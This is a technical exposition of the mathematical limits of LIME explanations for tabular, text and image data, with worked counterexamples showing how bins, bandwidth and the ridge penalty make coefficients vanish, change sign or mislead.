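At large bandwidths, the samples outside the bin are mostly below it, because the bin is above the mean, so being in the bin means a larger x₂ and a smaller f. At ν = 0.3, most of the weight outside the bin is just past the upper edge, which is closer to the instance than the lower edge. Being in the bin then means a smaller x₂ and a larger f. Both coefficients are correct comparisons, but the bandwidth determines what LIME compares the instance with.

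The calculation doesn't quite fit the published plots. Garreau and von Luxburg don't state ξ, μ or σ for these runs. If μ = 0 and σ = 1, the earlier coefficient of −4.1 at ν = 1 requires a value of about 0.09 for the second feature, and a feature with that value has no critical bandwidth. The two runs may have differed in more than the bandwidth, but the derivation of the critical bandwidth doesn't depend on them.

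The proof omits the ridge penalty, but Garreau and von Luxburg expect that including one would make coefficients even more likely to vanish. The penalty could matter a good deal at ν = 0.53. With ten features and σ = 1, 10,000 samples have a combined weight of at most about 5, so the package's default penalty of 1 would noticeably shrink all the coefficients.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, still cite the vanishing coefficient as an established concern about LIME. The bandwidth can also change a coefficient's sign outside this simplified version. Garreau and Mardaoui plot the coefficient of one image patch against the bandwidth for an image classifier, and the coefficient changes sign.

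### The error at the instance

The surrogate also predicts a value of f at the instance itself. There every z_j is 1, so the prediction is the sum of the intercept and all the coefficients. In the limit this sum is

f(μ̃) − Σ_j a_jθ_j/α_j.

Since μ̃_j − θ_j/α_j is the average of x_j inside the instance's bin, and f is linear, the sum equals f(c), where c is the point whose coordinates are these averages. The surrogate cannot tell ξ apart from any other point that shares all its bins, so it returns the average output for the whole group. Its error at ξ is

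f(c) − f(ξ) = Σ_j a_j(c_j − ξ_j).

In the earlier example with ξ₁ = 1, the average inside the bin is 1.18. For f = 10x₁, the surrogate therefore predicts 11.8 at the instance, while the model's output is 10. More samples bring the prediction closer to 11.8, so they don't remove the error. The error is zero only if ξ is at the average point or if the errors from different features cancel. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this by repeating the ten-feature test 100 times, and the errors clustered around a nonzero value.

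They suggest that this error can hint at how reliable an explanation is. It is only a weak hint, because a narrower bandwidth can reduce the error without bringing the coefficients closer to the slopes. As ν approaches zero, the average point c moves to ξ and the error disappears. Meanwhile the average outside the bin moves to the nearest edge, so the coefficient approaches a_j times the distance from that edge to ξ_j, with a minus sign if the nearest edge is the upper one. The surrogate then predicts f(ξ) perfectly, but the sign of each coefficient depends on which edge of the bin is closer. In practice a run would break down before reaching that point, because hardly any sample outside the bin would have enough weight to affect the fit.

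### From linear models to the package

Garreau and von Luxburg chose a linear model partly to see whether LIME works in a simple case. Since it already behaves imperfectly there, they expect it to do worse on more complicated models. They also argue that f only needs to be linear near ξ, since distant samples have little weight, and that a limit on how strongly f curves there might be enough if the bandwidth is not too large. In support, they trained a nonlinear kernel ridge regression on the Boston data and put its estimated partial derivatives into the formula. At ν = 1 the coefficients roughly agreed with the predictions. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one smooth model, and the same check would not work for a random forest, which has no useful partial derivatives.

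"Explaining the Explainer: A First Theoretical Analysis of LIME" left open general models, the LIME package's own distance, columns with different spreads, and the ridge penalty. In August 2020, "Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME" gave a limit formula for default tabular LIME that covers nonlinear models, and showed that the bins cause further cancellations.

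## An explicit limit for default tabular LIME, August 2020

Garreau and von Luxburg's August 2020 formula holds for any bounded model and uses the LIME package's default sampling and weighting for tabular data.

### What the theorem covers

Every column has p bins, and LIME picks each of them with probability 1/p before it draws a value inside the bin.

Because D² counts the columns in which the sample's bin differs from the instance's, the weight is a product with one factor per column. The factor is 1 if the bins match and

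w = exp(−1/(2ν²))

if they differ.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- f is bounded over the range that the bins cover. Probabilities always are, and so is a linear model, because the bins end at the smallest and largest values in the training data.
- The ridge penalty is zero.
- The surrogate keeps all d features.
- The instance lies inside the range of the bins.

### The formula

As in January, the limit explanation is Σ⁻¹Γ, so the work lies in calculating the two tables of expected values. Let

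c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p)w

be the average weight factor of one column. Because the columns are independent, the averages multiply. The average weight of a sample is E[π] = c^d. For a single feature E[πz_j] = c^(d−1)/p, and for two different features E[πz_jz_k] = c^(d−2)/p². Σ contains only these three numbers, which makes it possible to invert by hand. Theorem 1 gives the result:

β_j^f = c^(−d) · [ p²c²/(pc − 1) · E[π z_j f(x)] − pc/(pc − 1) · E[π f(x)] ].

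The theorem also gives a number of samples that is enough to bring a run within any chosen distance of this limit.

The formula depends on the model f only through two expected values. One averages f over all perturbed samples, and the other averages it over the samples in the instance's bin for column j. Neither requires f to be smooth, so the formula applies to random forests as well as neural networks. The settings determine everything else, since p is the number of bins, c contains the bandwidth, and the expected values also depend on the bin edges and the Gaussians inside the bins.

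A change of viewpoint makes the formula easier to read. Suppose that a sample with half the weight simply occurs half as often. In this reweighted population the columns are still independent, and a sample shares the instance's bin in a given column with probability q = 1/(pc). Theorem 1 then becomes

β_j^f = (weighted average of f when z_j = 1) − (weighted average of f when z_j = 0).

This is the inside-minus-outside comparison from the January formula, but it compares the outputs of f directly, and f doesn't have to be linear.

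At a very wide bandwidth all weights approach 1, and the formula simplifies to

β_j^f = p/(p − 1) · (average of f when column j is in ξ's bin − overall average of f).

The factor p/(p − 1) corrects for the fact that the overall average includes the samples inside the bin, which makes the difference smaller. Suppose a credit model gives an average approval probability of 0.50 to samples in the applicant's age bin and 0.30 to samples in the other three bins. The overall average is 0.35, and the coefficient for age is 4/3 × 0.15 = 0.20, which equals 0.50 − 0.30.

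The bin edges come from the training data, so the limit depends on that data as well as on f. In their January experiments, Garreau and von Luxburg found that quartiles estimated from 500 training rows were very close to the true quartiles. Two training sets of that size from the same source should therefore produce similar bins.

### Where the package departs from the assumptions

The package's ridge penalty of 1 has little effect at the default bandwidth. For ten columns, 5,000 samples have a combined weight of about 2,590, so the penalty shrinks each coefficient by roughly 0.2%. The unperturbed instance is one sample in 5,000 and has no effect on the limit.

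For tables with more than ten columns, the package keeps only the ten features with the largest coefficients and fits again. Feature selection doesn't change these coefficients in the limit. Dropping variables from an ordinary regression can change the coefficients of the rest, but the z_j are independent in the reweighted population, so each limiting coefficient is the same whichever other features the surrogate includes. The package's output therefore approaches the ten largest entries of β^f, unless there is a tie for tenth place.

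The package picks each bin with probability equal to the bin's share of the training data. Quartile bins have equal shares unless many rows have the same value, as in a column of insurance claims where most entries are zero. Hugging Face's copy of the code treats categorical columns the same way: it draws each category with its frequency in the training data, and z_j is 1 if the category matches the instance's. In both cases the inside-minus-outside formula still holds, because the columns remain independent. The only change is that the factor p/(p − 1) in the wide-bandwidth version becomes 1/(1 − r), where r is the share of the training data in the instance's bin or category.

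### How local the default weights are

The wide-bandwidth formula matters in practice because the default bandwidth is wide. Even a sample that differs from the instance in every column has a weight of about 0.41. Garreau and von Luxburg misstate the default bandwidth as √(0.75d), which would make this weight exp(−2/3), or about 0.51.

Since the largest possible weight is 1, the nearest sample counts less than two and a half times as much as the farthest. That ratio overstates the effect of the weights, because hardly any samples are near the instance. With ten columns of four bins each, a typical sample shares two or three bins with the instance. Among 5,000 samples, only about two should share eight or more, apart from the instance itself.

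The probability q shows how far the weights move the population towards the instance. The average number of shared bins is d/4 without weights and dq with them:

| Columns | Shared bins, equal weights | Shared bins, default weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| 50 | 12.50 | 12.67 |

The default weights add less than a fifth of a bin, however many columns there are, and the gain approaches one sixth of a bin as the number of columns, d, grows. It would be smaller still with the bandwidth of √(0.75d). The default package's limit explanation is therefore close to a comparison of averages over the whole range of the training data. It is "local" mainly because it compares the instance's own bins with the others.

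Christoph Molnar, in his book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, objects that LIME draws its samples from the centre of the training data instead of around the instance, and that nobody has a good method for choosing the kernel width. He asks where the 0.75 comes from. He also sees an advantage in the wide sampling, because some samples are then more likely to get a different prediction from the instance, and LIME can't learn anything if all the predictions are the same.

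The package has a `sample_around_instance` option, but the code uses it only when binning is off. Binning is on by default, so switching on this option alone does not change the samples.

Reducing the bandwidth makes the explanation more local, but it also reduces the combined weight of the samples. For a weighted sample to share half of its bins with the instance on average, w must be 1/3, which requires a bandwidth of 0.67. With ten columns, the average weight is then 2^(−10), so 5,000 random samples have a combined weight of about 5. That is small enough for the default penalty and the instance's own row to distort the fit.

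### Sums of models and small changes

Linearity is one of three properties that hold for every bounded model. If two models f and h have limit explanations β^f and β^h, then f + h has the limit explanation β^f + β^h. Multiplying a model by a constant multiplies its coefficients by the same constant. Both facts follow because the model enters the formula only through averages.

Linearity is useful for models that consist of simpler parts. A random forest for regression outputs the average of its trees, so its limit explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. Linearity also links LIME's explanations for different classes. The class probabilities add up to 1 for every sample, and a constant model has zero coefficients, so each feature's coefficients add up to zero across the classes. With two classes, one explanation is the negative of the other.

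The property depends on keeping all the features. If LIME returns only ten out of fifty, it may select different features for f, h and f + h, and then the explanations of f and h won't sum to the explanation of f + h.

Garreau and von Luxburg's Proposition 2 bounds the distance between the limit explanations of two models by the largest difference between their outputs. A simple version follows from the inside-minus-outside formula. If f and h differ by at most ε within the range of the bins, each of the two averages differs by at most ε, so each coefficient differs by at most 2ε. For example, if retraining a classifier changes no probability by more than 0.01, each coefficient stays within 0.02 of its old value. A coefficient of 0.05 would therefore keep its sign, but one of 0.01 might not.

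The coefficients also can't all change by 2ε at once. By linearity, their changes are the coefficients of the best linear fit to f − h. The variance of that fit is q(1 − q) times the sum of the squared coefficients. It can't exceed the variance of f − h, which is at most ε². With four bins and the default bandwidth, the Euclidean distance between the two explanations is therefore at most about 2.3ε, even for a table with hundreds of columns.

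Proposition 2 doesn't cover input instability, so it doesn't rule out a jump in the explanation when the instance crosses the edge of a bin.

The condition is also strict because the two models must agree on every sample LIME could draw. Molnar points out that LIME can produce unlikely data points because it ignores correlations between columns. For example, it might combine an age of 19 with forty years of work experience. If two models agree on every realistic person but differ on such combinations, Proposition 2 gives no useful bound on how far their explanations differ.

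### Features that the model never uses

The third property, called the dummy property, is that a feature's coefficient is zero if f never uses that feature. The January formula gave this only for linear models, but Proposition 9 proves it for every bounded f, including models with steps and interactions.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that f ignores column j. Let G be the product of f and the weight factors of all the other columns. Then G has nothing to do with column j, so it is independent of z_j. The two expected values in Theorem 1 become

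E[π f(x)] = c · E[G] and E[π z_j f(x)] = (1/p) · E[G].

In the first, the weight factor of column j contributes its average, c. In the second, z_j keeps only the samples that match the instance in column j. Their weight factor is 1, and they make up a fraction 1/p of the total. Putting both into the formula gives

p²c²/(pc − 1) · 1/p − pc/(pc − 1) · c = 0.

The argument relies on LIME sampling the columns independently, which also produces unrealistic rows, so it is hard to make the rows realistic and keep the argument valid. Suppose a model uses only age, outputting 1 for people in the oldest quarter and 0 for everyone else, and the instance is someone in the youngest quarter with little work experience. Now replace LIME's samples with real people, whose experience tends to increase with age. Outside the instance's age bin, the people who share its experience bin are mostly in the second-youngest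 quarter, where the output is 0. Those with more experience are often in the oldest quarter, where it is 1. The surrogate's single 0/1 age variable has the same value for both groups, so the fit uses experience to separate them. Experience then gets a negative coefficient even though the model doesn't use it. DLIME, which fits its surrogate to real training rows, does nothing to prevent this.

The dummy property holds in the limit, but in a single run an unused feature usually gets a small nonzero coefficient from sampling noise, and the package lists it if the table has ten columns or fewer. A feature the model does use can also have a zero coefficient in the limit, as happens at the critical bandwidth in the January version.

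### Additive models

A model is additive if it is a sum of separate functions of the columns:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d).

Linear models are the simplest case, but the individual functions can be curves or steps. The last two properties of the formula that this case needs are already in place. By linearity, the explanation of f is the sum of the explanations of its parts. By the dummy property, the part f_k contributes nothing to the coefficient of any other column. So each coefficient depends only on the function for its own column, which is Garreau and von Luxburg's Proposition 3. In the default procedure,

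β_j^f = (average of f_j in ξ's bin) − (average of f_j over the other p − 1 bins).

The bandwidth no longer appears because a sample outside the instance's bin in column j gets the same factor w whichever other bin it is in, so the weights can't change the average over those bins. With the package's own distance, changing the bandwidth therefore can't make an additive model's coefficient vanish or change sign, although it could in the January version.

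The same reasoning limits the scope of one of Molnar's objections. He plots a curved model with a single input, fits straight lines with three kernel widths, and asks whether the true effect at x = 1.6 is negative, positive or zero. His lines use the value of x itself. Any model with one input is additive, so with LIME's default bins its coefficient has the same limit at every kernel width.

The choice of bins still affects the coefficient, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a linear model has slope 1 in a column whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the instance has the value 82. With quartile bins, the instance is in the bin from 75 to 100. The column's average is 87.5 inside that bin and 37.5 outside it, so the coefficient is 50. With decile bins, which the package also offers, the instance's bin runs from 80 to 90, the averages are 85 and about 46.1, and the coefficient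 falls to 38.9.

Many models that people think of as additive are not additive in the output that LIME explains. A logistic regression adds up its weighted inputs to get log-odds and converts these to a probability with an S-shaped curve. The effect of one input on the probability therefore depends on the others. In classification mode, the package requires probabilities and warns the user if they don't add up to 1. To get separate coefficients for each column of a logistic regression, a user could instead pass its log-odds to the package in regression mode, which accepts any single number as output.

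For models with interactions, the bandwidth does affect the limit, because LIME averages over values in the other columns and the bandwidth changes how those values are weighted. For the product z₁z₂, both coefficients equal q. In a table with ten columns, q is 0.25 with equal weights, 0.27 at the default bandwidth and 0.50 at a bandwidth of 0.67.

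## Counterexamples drawn from the tabular formula

With an explicit formula for the limit, we can calculate LIME's explanation of a model simple enough to check by eye. Garreau and von Luxburg did this for linear models, trees and kernels. In several cases, the coefficients converge to definite values that give a false impression of the model. The limits below include no ridge penalty unless stated otherwise.

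### Bins that cancel a feature

Suppose the training values in a column are spread evenly from −10 to 10, f is linear, and the instance has the value 1. LIME's coefficient for the column is f's slope in that column times the difference between the column's average inside the instance's bin and its average outside it.

With four bins, the instance is in the bin from 0 to 5, where the average is 2.5. The other three bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, which together average −5/6. The difference is 10/3, so the coefficient is 10/3 times the slope.

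With five bins, the instance is in the middle bin, from −2 to 2, where the average is 0. The averages in the other four bins are −8, −4, 4 and 8, and their mean is also 0. The coefficient is therefore zero, whatever the slope.

Garreau and von Luxburg compared four bins with five on a linear model with ten columns, using 5,000 samples and 100 runs. Switching to five bins brought all ten coefficients close to zero, although the model and the instance were the same. Here the number of bins makes the coefficients vanish, whereas the simplified January setting required a critical bandwidth.

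The zero is correct as a comparison, since on average f is no higher in the middle bin than in the others, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model ignores the feature.

Quartiles and deciles give an even number of bins, so a symmetrical column never has a bin centred on its mean. The problem can still occur in a skewed column. For example, in a column with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1, a common model for waiting times, the third quartile bin runs from 0.69 to 1.39. LIME's samples average about 1.01 inside that bin and 1.10 outside it, so the coefficient is about −0.09 times the slope. For instances in the top bin, it is about 2.1 times the slope. The default settings therefore give this feature a coefficient close to zero, with the opposite sign to the slope, for a quarter of all instances.

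### One explanation for a whole cell

The bins of all the columns together divide the input space into box-shaped cells. All instances in a cell have the same limit explanation, because LIME uses the instance only to look up its bins. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a kernel regression trained on the Wine dataset. Their explanations for one wine and for another point drawn from the same cell differed only by sampling noise.

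This rules out completeness, the property that the attributions sum to f's output at the instance minus a baseline. With the intercept as the baseline, completeness requires the surrogate to equal f at the instance. But the surrogate has a single value for the whole cell, as in the January version. For f(x) = x and the bin from 0 to 5, that value is 2.5.

Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more bins, or none, if the exact value of the instance matters. Ten bins would cut the largest error in this example from 2.5 to 1, but they would also change the coefficient.

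The explanation can jump at the edge of a cell. With four bins and a slope of 1, an instance at −0.01 gets a coefficient of −10/3 and one at 0.01 gets +10/3, although the model's outputs differ by only 0.02. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio of explanation change to input change is about 333 for this pair. The ratio grows without limit as the two points approach the edge, even though f is a straight line.

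Such crossings are fairly common in tables with many columns. If an instance moves up by one percentile in each of ten independent columns, it has about a 26% chance of crossing a quartile edge. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that these jumps may explain the instability Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed. This explanation could hold for Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tabular data, if they left binning on, but not for their digit images, which LIME divides into patches.

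For linear models, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula satisfies demand monotonicity, although they also argue that the change of sign at an edge violates it. This property requires that a feature's attribution never fall as its value rises if f increases with that feature. As the instance moves up through the four bins, the coefficient for a slope of 1 rises in jumps from −10 to −10/3, 10/3 and 10.

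### Bumps far from the instance

The next counterexample concerns the third question, whether the limit describes f near the instance. It uses two columns with four bins each, which make a 4×4 grid of cells. The function f is 1 on one cell, the bump, and 0 on the other fifteen.

At a very wide bandwidth, all samples count equally, and we can find the coefficients by counting cells. Suppose the instance shares the bump's bin in column 1 but not in column 2. Four cells have the instance's bin in column 1, and one of them is the bump, so f averages 1/4 there. It averages 0 over the other twelve cells, so the first coefficient is 1/4. For column 2, f averages 0 over the four cells in the instance's bin and 1/12 over the other twelve, so the second coefficient is −1/12.

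| Position of the instance | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Surrogate at ξ | f(ξ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the bump | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Same bin as the bump in column 1 only | 1/4 | −1/12 | 0.19 | 0 |
| No bin in common | −1/12 | −1/12 | −0.06 | 0 |

An instance on the bump and one three cells away along column 2 get the same coefficient for column 1, even though changing column 1 alone cannot affect the output at the distant instance. LIME records only whether a sample's bin matches the instance's, not how far apart the bins are, so all three cells in line with the bump get the same pair of coefficients.

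The default bandwidth for two columns, 1.06, helps only a little, giving a first coefficient of 0.34 on the bump and 0.22 at the distant instance.

Suppose a model flags insurance claims that are both large and from new customers. LIME's stated aim is to describe the model's behaviour near a particular claim, and if that claim is small, replacing a new customer with an existing one makes no difference. One could defend a positive distant coefficient for "new customer" on the grounds that the claim meets one of the two conditions, but that is a fact about the model across the whole dataset.

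### Trees, switches and kernels

Decision trees consist of such bumps. A tree assigns one value to each leaf, and if every split uses a single column, each leaf is a rectangle. Garreau and von Luxburg first cut the leaves along the grid lines, so that each piece A lies within one cell. Let I(A) be the share of that cell's samples that land in A, and let m be the number of columns in which the piece and the instance are in different bins. As before, w is the factor by which the weight shrinks for each bin that differs, and c is the average weight factor of one column. Their Proposition 6 gives the explanation of a function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere:

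- If A is in the instance's bin for column j, the coefficient is I(A)·w^m / (pc)^(d−1).
- If it isn't, the coefficient is −I(A)·w^(m−1) / ((p − 1)(pc)^(d−1)).

With p = 4, d = 2, I(A) = 1 and w = 1, these expressions give the 1/4 and −1/12 in the table. By linearity, the explanation of the whole tree is the sum of its pieces' explanations, each multiplied by the tree's value on that piece. This is Corollary 7, which also covers random forests if each piece is small enough to fit inside a single leaf of every tree.

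The formula's predictions matched 100 runs on trees of depth three, in tables with up to 20 columns. In another test, Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on a bump in two dimensions and explained its predictions at three points, one on the bump and two far away but in line with it. The first coefficient remained high at both distant points, which they call undesirable.

They reply that such alignments are less common in high dimensions, and they expect the local variation of complicated models to outweigh the effect. The first argument is only partly right. As the number of columns grows, an instance rarely shares most of its bins with a distant bump. But the chance of sharing a bin in any one column stays at one in four, and at a wide bandwidth one shared bin is enough to give that column its full coefficient. A leaf of a depth-three tree also involves at most three columns, even in a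 table with a hundred. The coefficient does shrink for a bump that is narrow in every column. With ten columns and a wide bandwidth, it is at most 4^(−9), about four millionths. Nobody would notice an artefact that small, but the bump would also go unnoticed in the explanation of an instance on top of it. The second argument is a conjecture that they did not test.

A model that switches between two rules produces a similar artefact. Amoukou and Brunel consider a function f that equals a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when x₆ is zero or negative and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ when x₆ is positive. At an instance with negative x₆, x₃ has no influence. But if x₆ is positive in half of the samples, LIME's coefficient for x₃ with a wide bandwidth is half what it would be if f always used x₃. With six columns, quartile bins and the default bandwidth, the coefficient is still 48% of what it would be if f always used x₃.

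Amoukou and Brunel report nonzero LIME coefficients for x₃ at such instances. Their test, as described, doesn't establish the point, because they set a₃ to zero. The function then never uses x₃, so its limit coefficient under default tabular LIME is zero by the dummy property. Either the published value of a₃ is a misprint, or the nonzero coefficients are sampling noise.

Smooth models are affected too. The Gaussian kernel

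f(x) = exp(−‖x − ζ‖² / 2γ²)

is a rounded bump of width γ around a point ζ, and kernel methods such as support vector machines often add up many of them. The kernel is a product of one factor per column, and Proposition 8 gives the average of each factor in each bin. If γ is much smaller than the bins, only the bin that contains ζ has a sizeable average.

For example, let two columns spread evenly from −10 to 10 with four bins each, and let γ = 1 and ζ = (2.5, 2.5). Each factor averages 0.62 in ζ's bin and about 0.0015 in a neighbouring one. For an instance at (2.5, −7.5), the wide-bandwidth coefficients are about 0.096 and −0.032. The model's output there is about 10^(−22), and moving the first column in either direction makes it smaller. Garreau and von Luxburg would prefer coefficients that point towards ζ, or at least small ones, because f is so flat at that distance.

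### Signs that change with the bandwidth

The earlier example f = z₁z₂ − 0.6z₁ already showed a coefficient changing sign with the bandwidth. With quartile bins, the coefficient of z₁ is 1/(1 + 3w) − 0.6:

| Bandwidth ν | Coefficient of z₁ |
|---|---|
| unlimited | −0.35 |
| 1.06 (default) | −0.26 |
| 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | +0.28 |
| approaching 0 | +0.40 |

At the instance, f is 0.4. It falls to 0 if only column 1 leaves its bin, so the first feature raises the output locally. Away from the instance, f is usually −0.6 when column 1 is in the instance's bin. A wide bandwidth gives more influence to these cases away from the instance.

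Garreau and von Luxburg found the same behaviour in a kernel regression on the Wine data. They ran LIME 100 times at each of several bandwidths, with 1,000 samples per run, and the coefficient of one of the first four features changed sign as the bandwidth varied. They call this worrying and note that such coefficients may be large enough to appear at the top of the list.

Amoukou and Brunel tried to measure how common such reversals are. They trained a random forest on 80% of the German credit data, which has 1,000 rows and 20 features. They then explained the remaining rows at two bandwidths, the median distance between pairs of data points and half that distance. About 20% of the coefficients changed sign.

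They describe halving the bandwidth as a slight change. A bigger problem is that they report no comparison with repeated runs at the same bandwidth. If a coefficient's limit is zero, its sign in each run is almost equally likely to be positive or negative, so it differs between two runs about half the time. If 40% of the coefficients were effectively zero, sampling noise alone would reverse 20% of all signs.

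A rough calculation suggests that noise played a large part. For 20 standardised columns, a typical distance between two rows is about 6.3. With quartile bins, halving a bandwidth of that size raises the probability that a reweighted sample shares a given bin with the instance from 0.252 to only 0.259. This shift should move the limit explanation very little and reverse only coefficients that were already close to zero. The 20% figure is therefore weak evidence about the limit, although the reversals in the Wine data and in the worked example are real.

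In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on census data to predict income, then rounded each person's age to the midpoint of a bin before passing it to the model. LIME's age coefficient changed under all six ways of binning, but the typical change was larger than the change from rerunning LIME with a different seed in only two of them, both with three bins. Patel switched off LIME's own binning, so the experiment doesn't test the cancellation or the jumps between cells.

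### What happens as the bandwidth approaches zero

Garreau and von Luxburg also say it is straightforward to show that every coefficient goes to zero as ν approaches 0. This can't be true in general of the unpenalised limit, because by their Corollary 4 the size of a linear model's explanation "does not depend on the bandwidth at all". With four bins and ξ just right of the centre, for example, the coefficient stays at 10/3 times the slope however small ν is.

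The correct limit for any bounded f follows from the inside-minus-outside formula. Each sample's weight is w raised to the number of columns in which its bin differs from the instance's, and w goes to zero as ν does.

1. Among the samples in the instance's bin for column j, those that match it in every other column have weight 1. All others have a weight of w or less. As w shrinks, the average of f inside the bin becomes its average over the instance's own cell.
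2. Every sample outside the bin has at least one factor of w, for column j itself. That common factor cancels when LIME takes a weighted average. What remains again favours samples that match the instance in all the other columns.

So as ν approaches 0,

β_j → (average of f in ξ's cell) − (average of f over the p − 1 cells that differ from it only in column j).

The error seems to come from a remark in the appendix that the average weight factor of every bin goes to zero with ν. But under the default weights, the factor for the instance's own bin is exactly 1 at every bandwidth. The denominator in Theorem 1, pc − 1, equals (p − 1)w and does go to zero, so the two terms of the formula can grow without bound while their difference approaches a finite value.

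For the instance in line with the bump, the coefficients go from (1/4, −1/12) at a wide bandwidth to (0, −1/3) as the bandwidth approaches zero. Column 1 no longer gets false credit, but the coefficient for column 2 grows in magnitude, because changing column 2 alone can reach the bump and LIME counts a jump across the whole column as a single step. Even the smallest bandwidth therefore restricts only the number of columns that change and doesn't limit how far each one moves.

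Yet in actual runs the coefficients do vanish. The plots for the Wine data show them going to zero at small bandwidths, and the cause is the ridge penalty, which Garreau and von Luxburg left at its default of 1 in their experiments and which dominates the fit at small bandwidths. For a linear model with two columns, a slope of 1 and 5,000 samples, the typical coefficient in the earlier four-bin example would be:

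| Bandwidth ν | Without penalty | With λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.30 | 3.33 | 2.61 |
| 0.25 | 3.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 3.33 | 0.01 |

More samples would undo the shrinkage, but at ν = 0.20 it would take about 140 million samples to bring the coefficient within 1% of 3.33.

*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports the same collapse with LIME's binning switched off. For a random forest trained on wine data, every coefficient was zero at a bandwidth of 0.1. Almost all the weight was on the instance itself, and any surrogate that passes through a single point fits it perfectly. Among those surrogates, the penalty is smallest for the one whose coefficients are all zero. *GLIME* gives a similar account of near-zero explanations for images.

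When LIME returns an empty explanation at a small bandwidth, the zeros come from the penalty and the limited number of samples, and have nothing to do with whether f uses the feature. The limit that LIME estimates does not itself go to zero.

### Wider bandwidths and other distances

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths to avoid the range where coefficients vanish and change sign. They consider the default bandwidth satisfactory because ν² grows in proportion to the number of columns, as does the largest possible squared distance. Large bandwidths do keep the coefficients from vanishing, and they stabilise the sign because the coefficients level off as ν grows. But the stable sign may be wrong locally, as it is for z₁z₂ − 0.6z₁. Large bandwidths also give a distant bump its greatest influence on a column in which the bump and the instance are aligned.

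Other evidence counts against always choosing a wide bandwidth. Visani and colleagues had already found that the surrogate's fit worsened as the bandwidth grew. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports a simulation in which smaller bandwidths more clearly recovered the structure built into the data. It warns that there is no accepted criterion for choosing the bandwidth when the structure is unknown, as does *BayLIME* (2020).

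Garreau and von Luxburg suggest a different remedy for the alignment artefacts, which is to use a distance that depends on the sample's actual values as well as on its bins. This would work in the bump example. Suppose the values in both columns are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the bump covers 0 to 5 in column 2, and the instance has the value −7.5 in that column. If the weights use ordinary distance with a bandwidth of 3, the false coefficient for column 1 drops from 1/4 to about 0.01. But the simplified version of January 2020 already used ordinary distance, and its bandwidth could cancel a feature's coefficient or reverse its sign even when the model was linear.

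## Limits for text and images, 2020–2021

LIME treats each word or image patch as either present or absent, so it needs no bins for text or images. Its explanations depend instead on how many words or patches it removes at a time, what it replaces them with and, for images, how it divides the picture into patches. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) proved in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that text explanations converge, and they derived a formula for the limit. Garreau and Mardaoui did the same for images.

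As in the tabular case, both theorems assume a bounded model, no ridge penalty and a surrogate that keeps every feature, and the limit is Σ⁻¹Γ. The image theorem also assumes that the patches and the replacement are fixed.

### How LIME removes words and patches

Text LIME draws the number of deleted words, s, uniformly from 1 to d, so its samples range from nearly complete texts to empty ones.

For an image, LIME creates each sample by removing each patch with probability 1/2. The large photographs in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments had about 60 patches on average. With 60 patches, 95% of the samples are missing between 22 and 38 of them. Even the sample closest to the original image, out of 1,000, is usually missing about 18.

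In both cases the weight depends only on how many features are missing:

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), with ν = 0.25 by default.

In a long text, the default weights raise the average share of words kept from 50% to about 70%. In an image with 60 patches, they raise the share of patches kept from 50% to only 51%, because nearly all samples are about equally far from the original.

Under the image rule, LIME removes patches independently of one another. Under the text rule, words tend to survive together, because a sample that keeps one word is more likely to keep many others. In a long text, LIME keeps a given word with a probability of about 1/2, which rises to about 2/3 if it has kept another particular word.

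### The common formula

Let α_p be the expected value of πz₁⋯z_p, which is the average weight of a sample if samples that lack any of p particular features count as zero. It doesn't matter which p features we pick, because both sampling rules treat all features alike. Σ contains only α₀, α₁ and α₂, and inverting it gives

β_j^f = (1/c_d) · { σ₁E[πf(x)] + σ₂E[πz_j f(x)] + σ₃ Σ_{k≠j} E[πz_k f(x)] },

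where

- c_d = (d − 1)α₀α₂ − dα₁² + α₀α₁
- σ₁ = −α₁
- σ₂ = [(d − 2)α₀α₂ − (d − 1)α₁² + α₀α₁] / (α₁ − α₂)
- σ₃ = (α₁² − α₀α₂) / (α₁ − α₂).

The formula is the same for text and images, but the α values differ. With a wide bandwidth, α_p is 1/2^p for images and about 1/(p + 1) for a long text. As with tabular data, the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations.

Subtracting one coefficient from another makes the formula much easier to read. Most terms cancel, because σ₂ − σ₃ = c_d/(α₁ − α₂), and what remains is

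β_j − β_k = (weighted average of f when LIME keeps j and removes k) − (weighted average of f when LIME keeps k and removes j).

This holds at every bandwidth, for words and for patches.

The individual coefficients also have simple forms when the bandwidth is wide. For images,

β_j = 2 · (average of f when patch j is present − overall average of f),

which equals the average with the patch minus the average without it. For text,

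β_j ≈ 3 · (average of f when word j is present − the mean of this average over all words).

So a patch's coefficient compares its presence with its absence, while a word's coefficient compares the word with the other words in the text. The approximation for text has an error of order 1/d, which matters when many words each have a small effect. If f is the share of words that remain, the approximation gives zero for every word, but the true coefficients are 1/d.

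### One rule with two limits

Suppose f is 1 if p particular features are all present and 0 otherwise. Let j be one of these p features and k a feature that is not. When LIME keeps k and removes j, f is 0. When it keeps j and removes k, f is 1 if it also keeps the other p − 1 features. The lead of j over k is therefore the probability that LIME keeps those p − 1 features in that case.

For images with a wide bandwidth, that probability is 1/2^(p−1), and patches outside the rule get a coefficient of zero. For text it is 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)), and words outside the rule get a coefficient of almost zero.

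| Parts in the rule, p | Each patch | Each word's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.045 |

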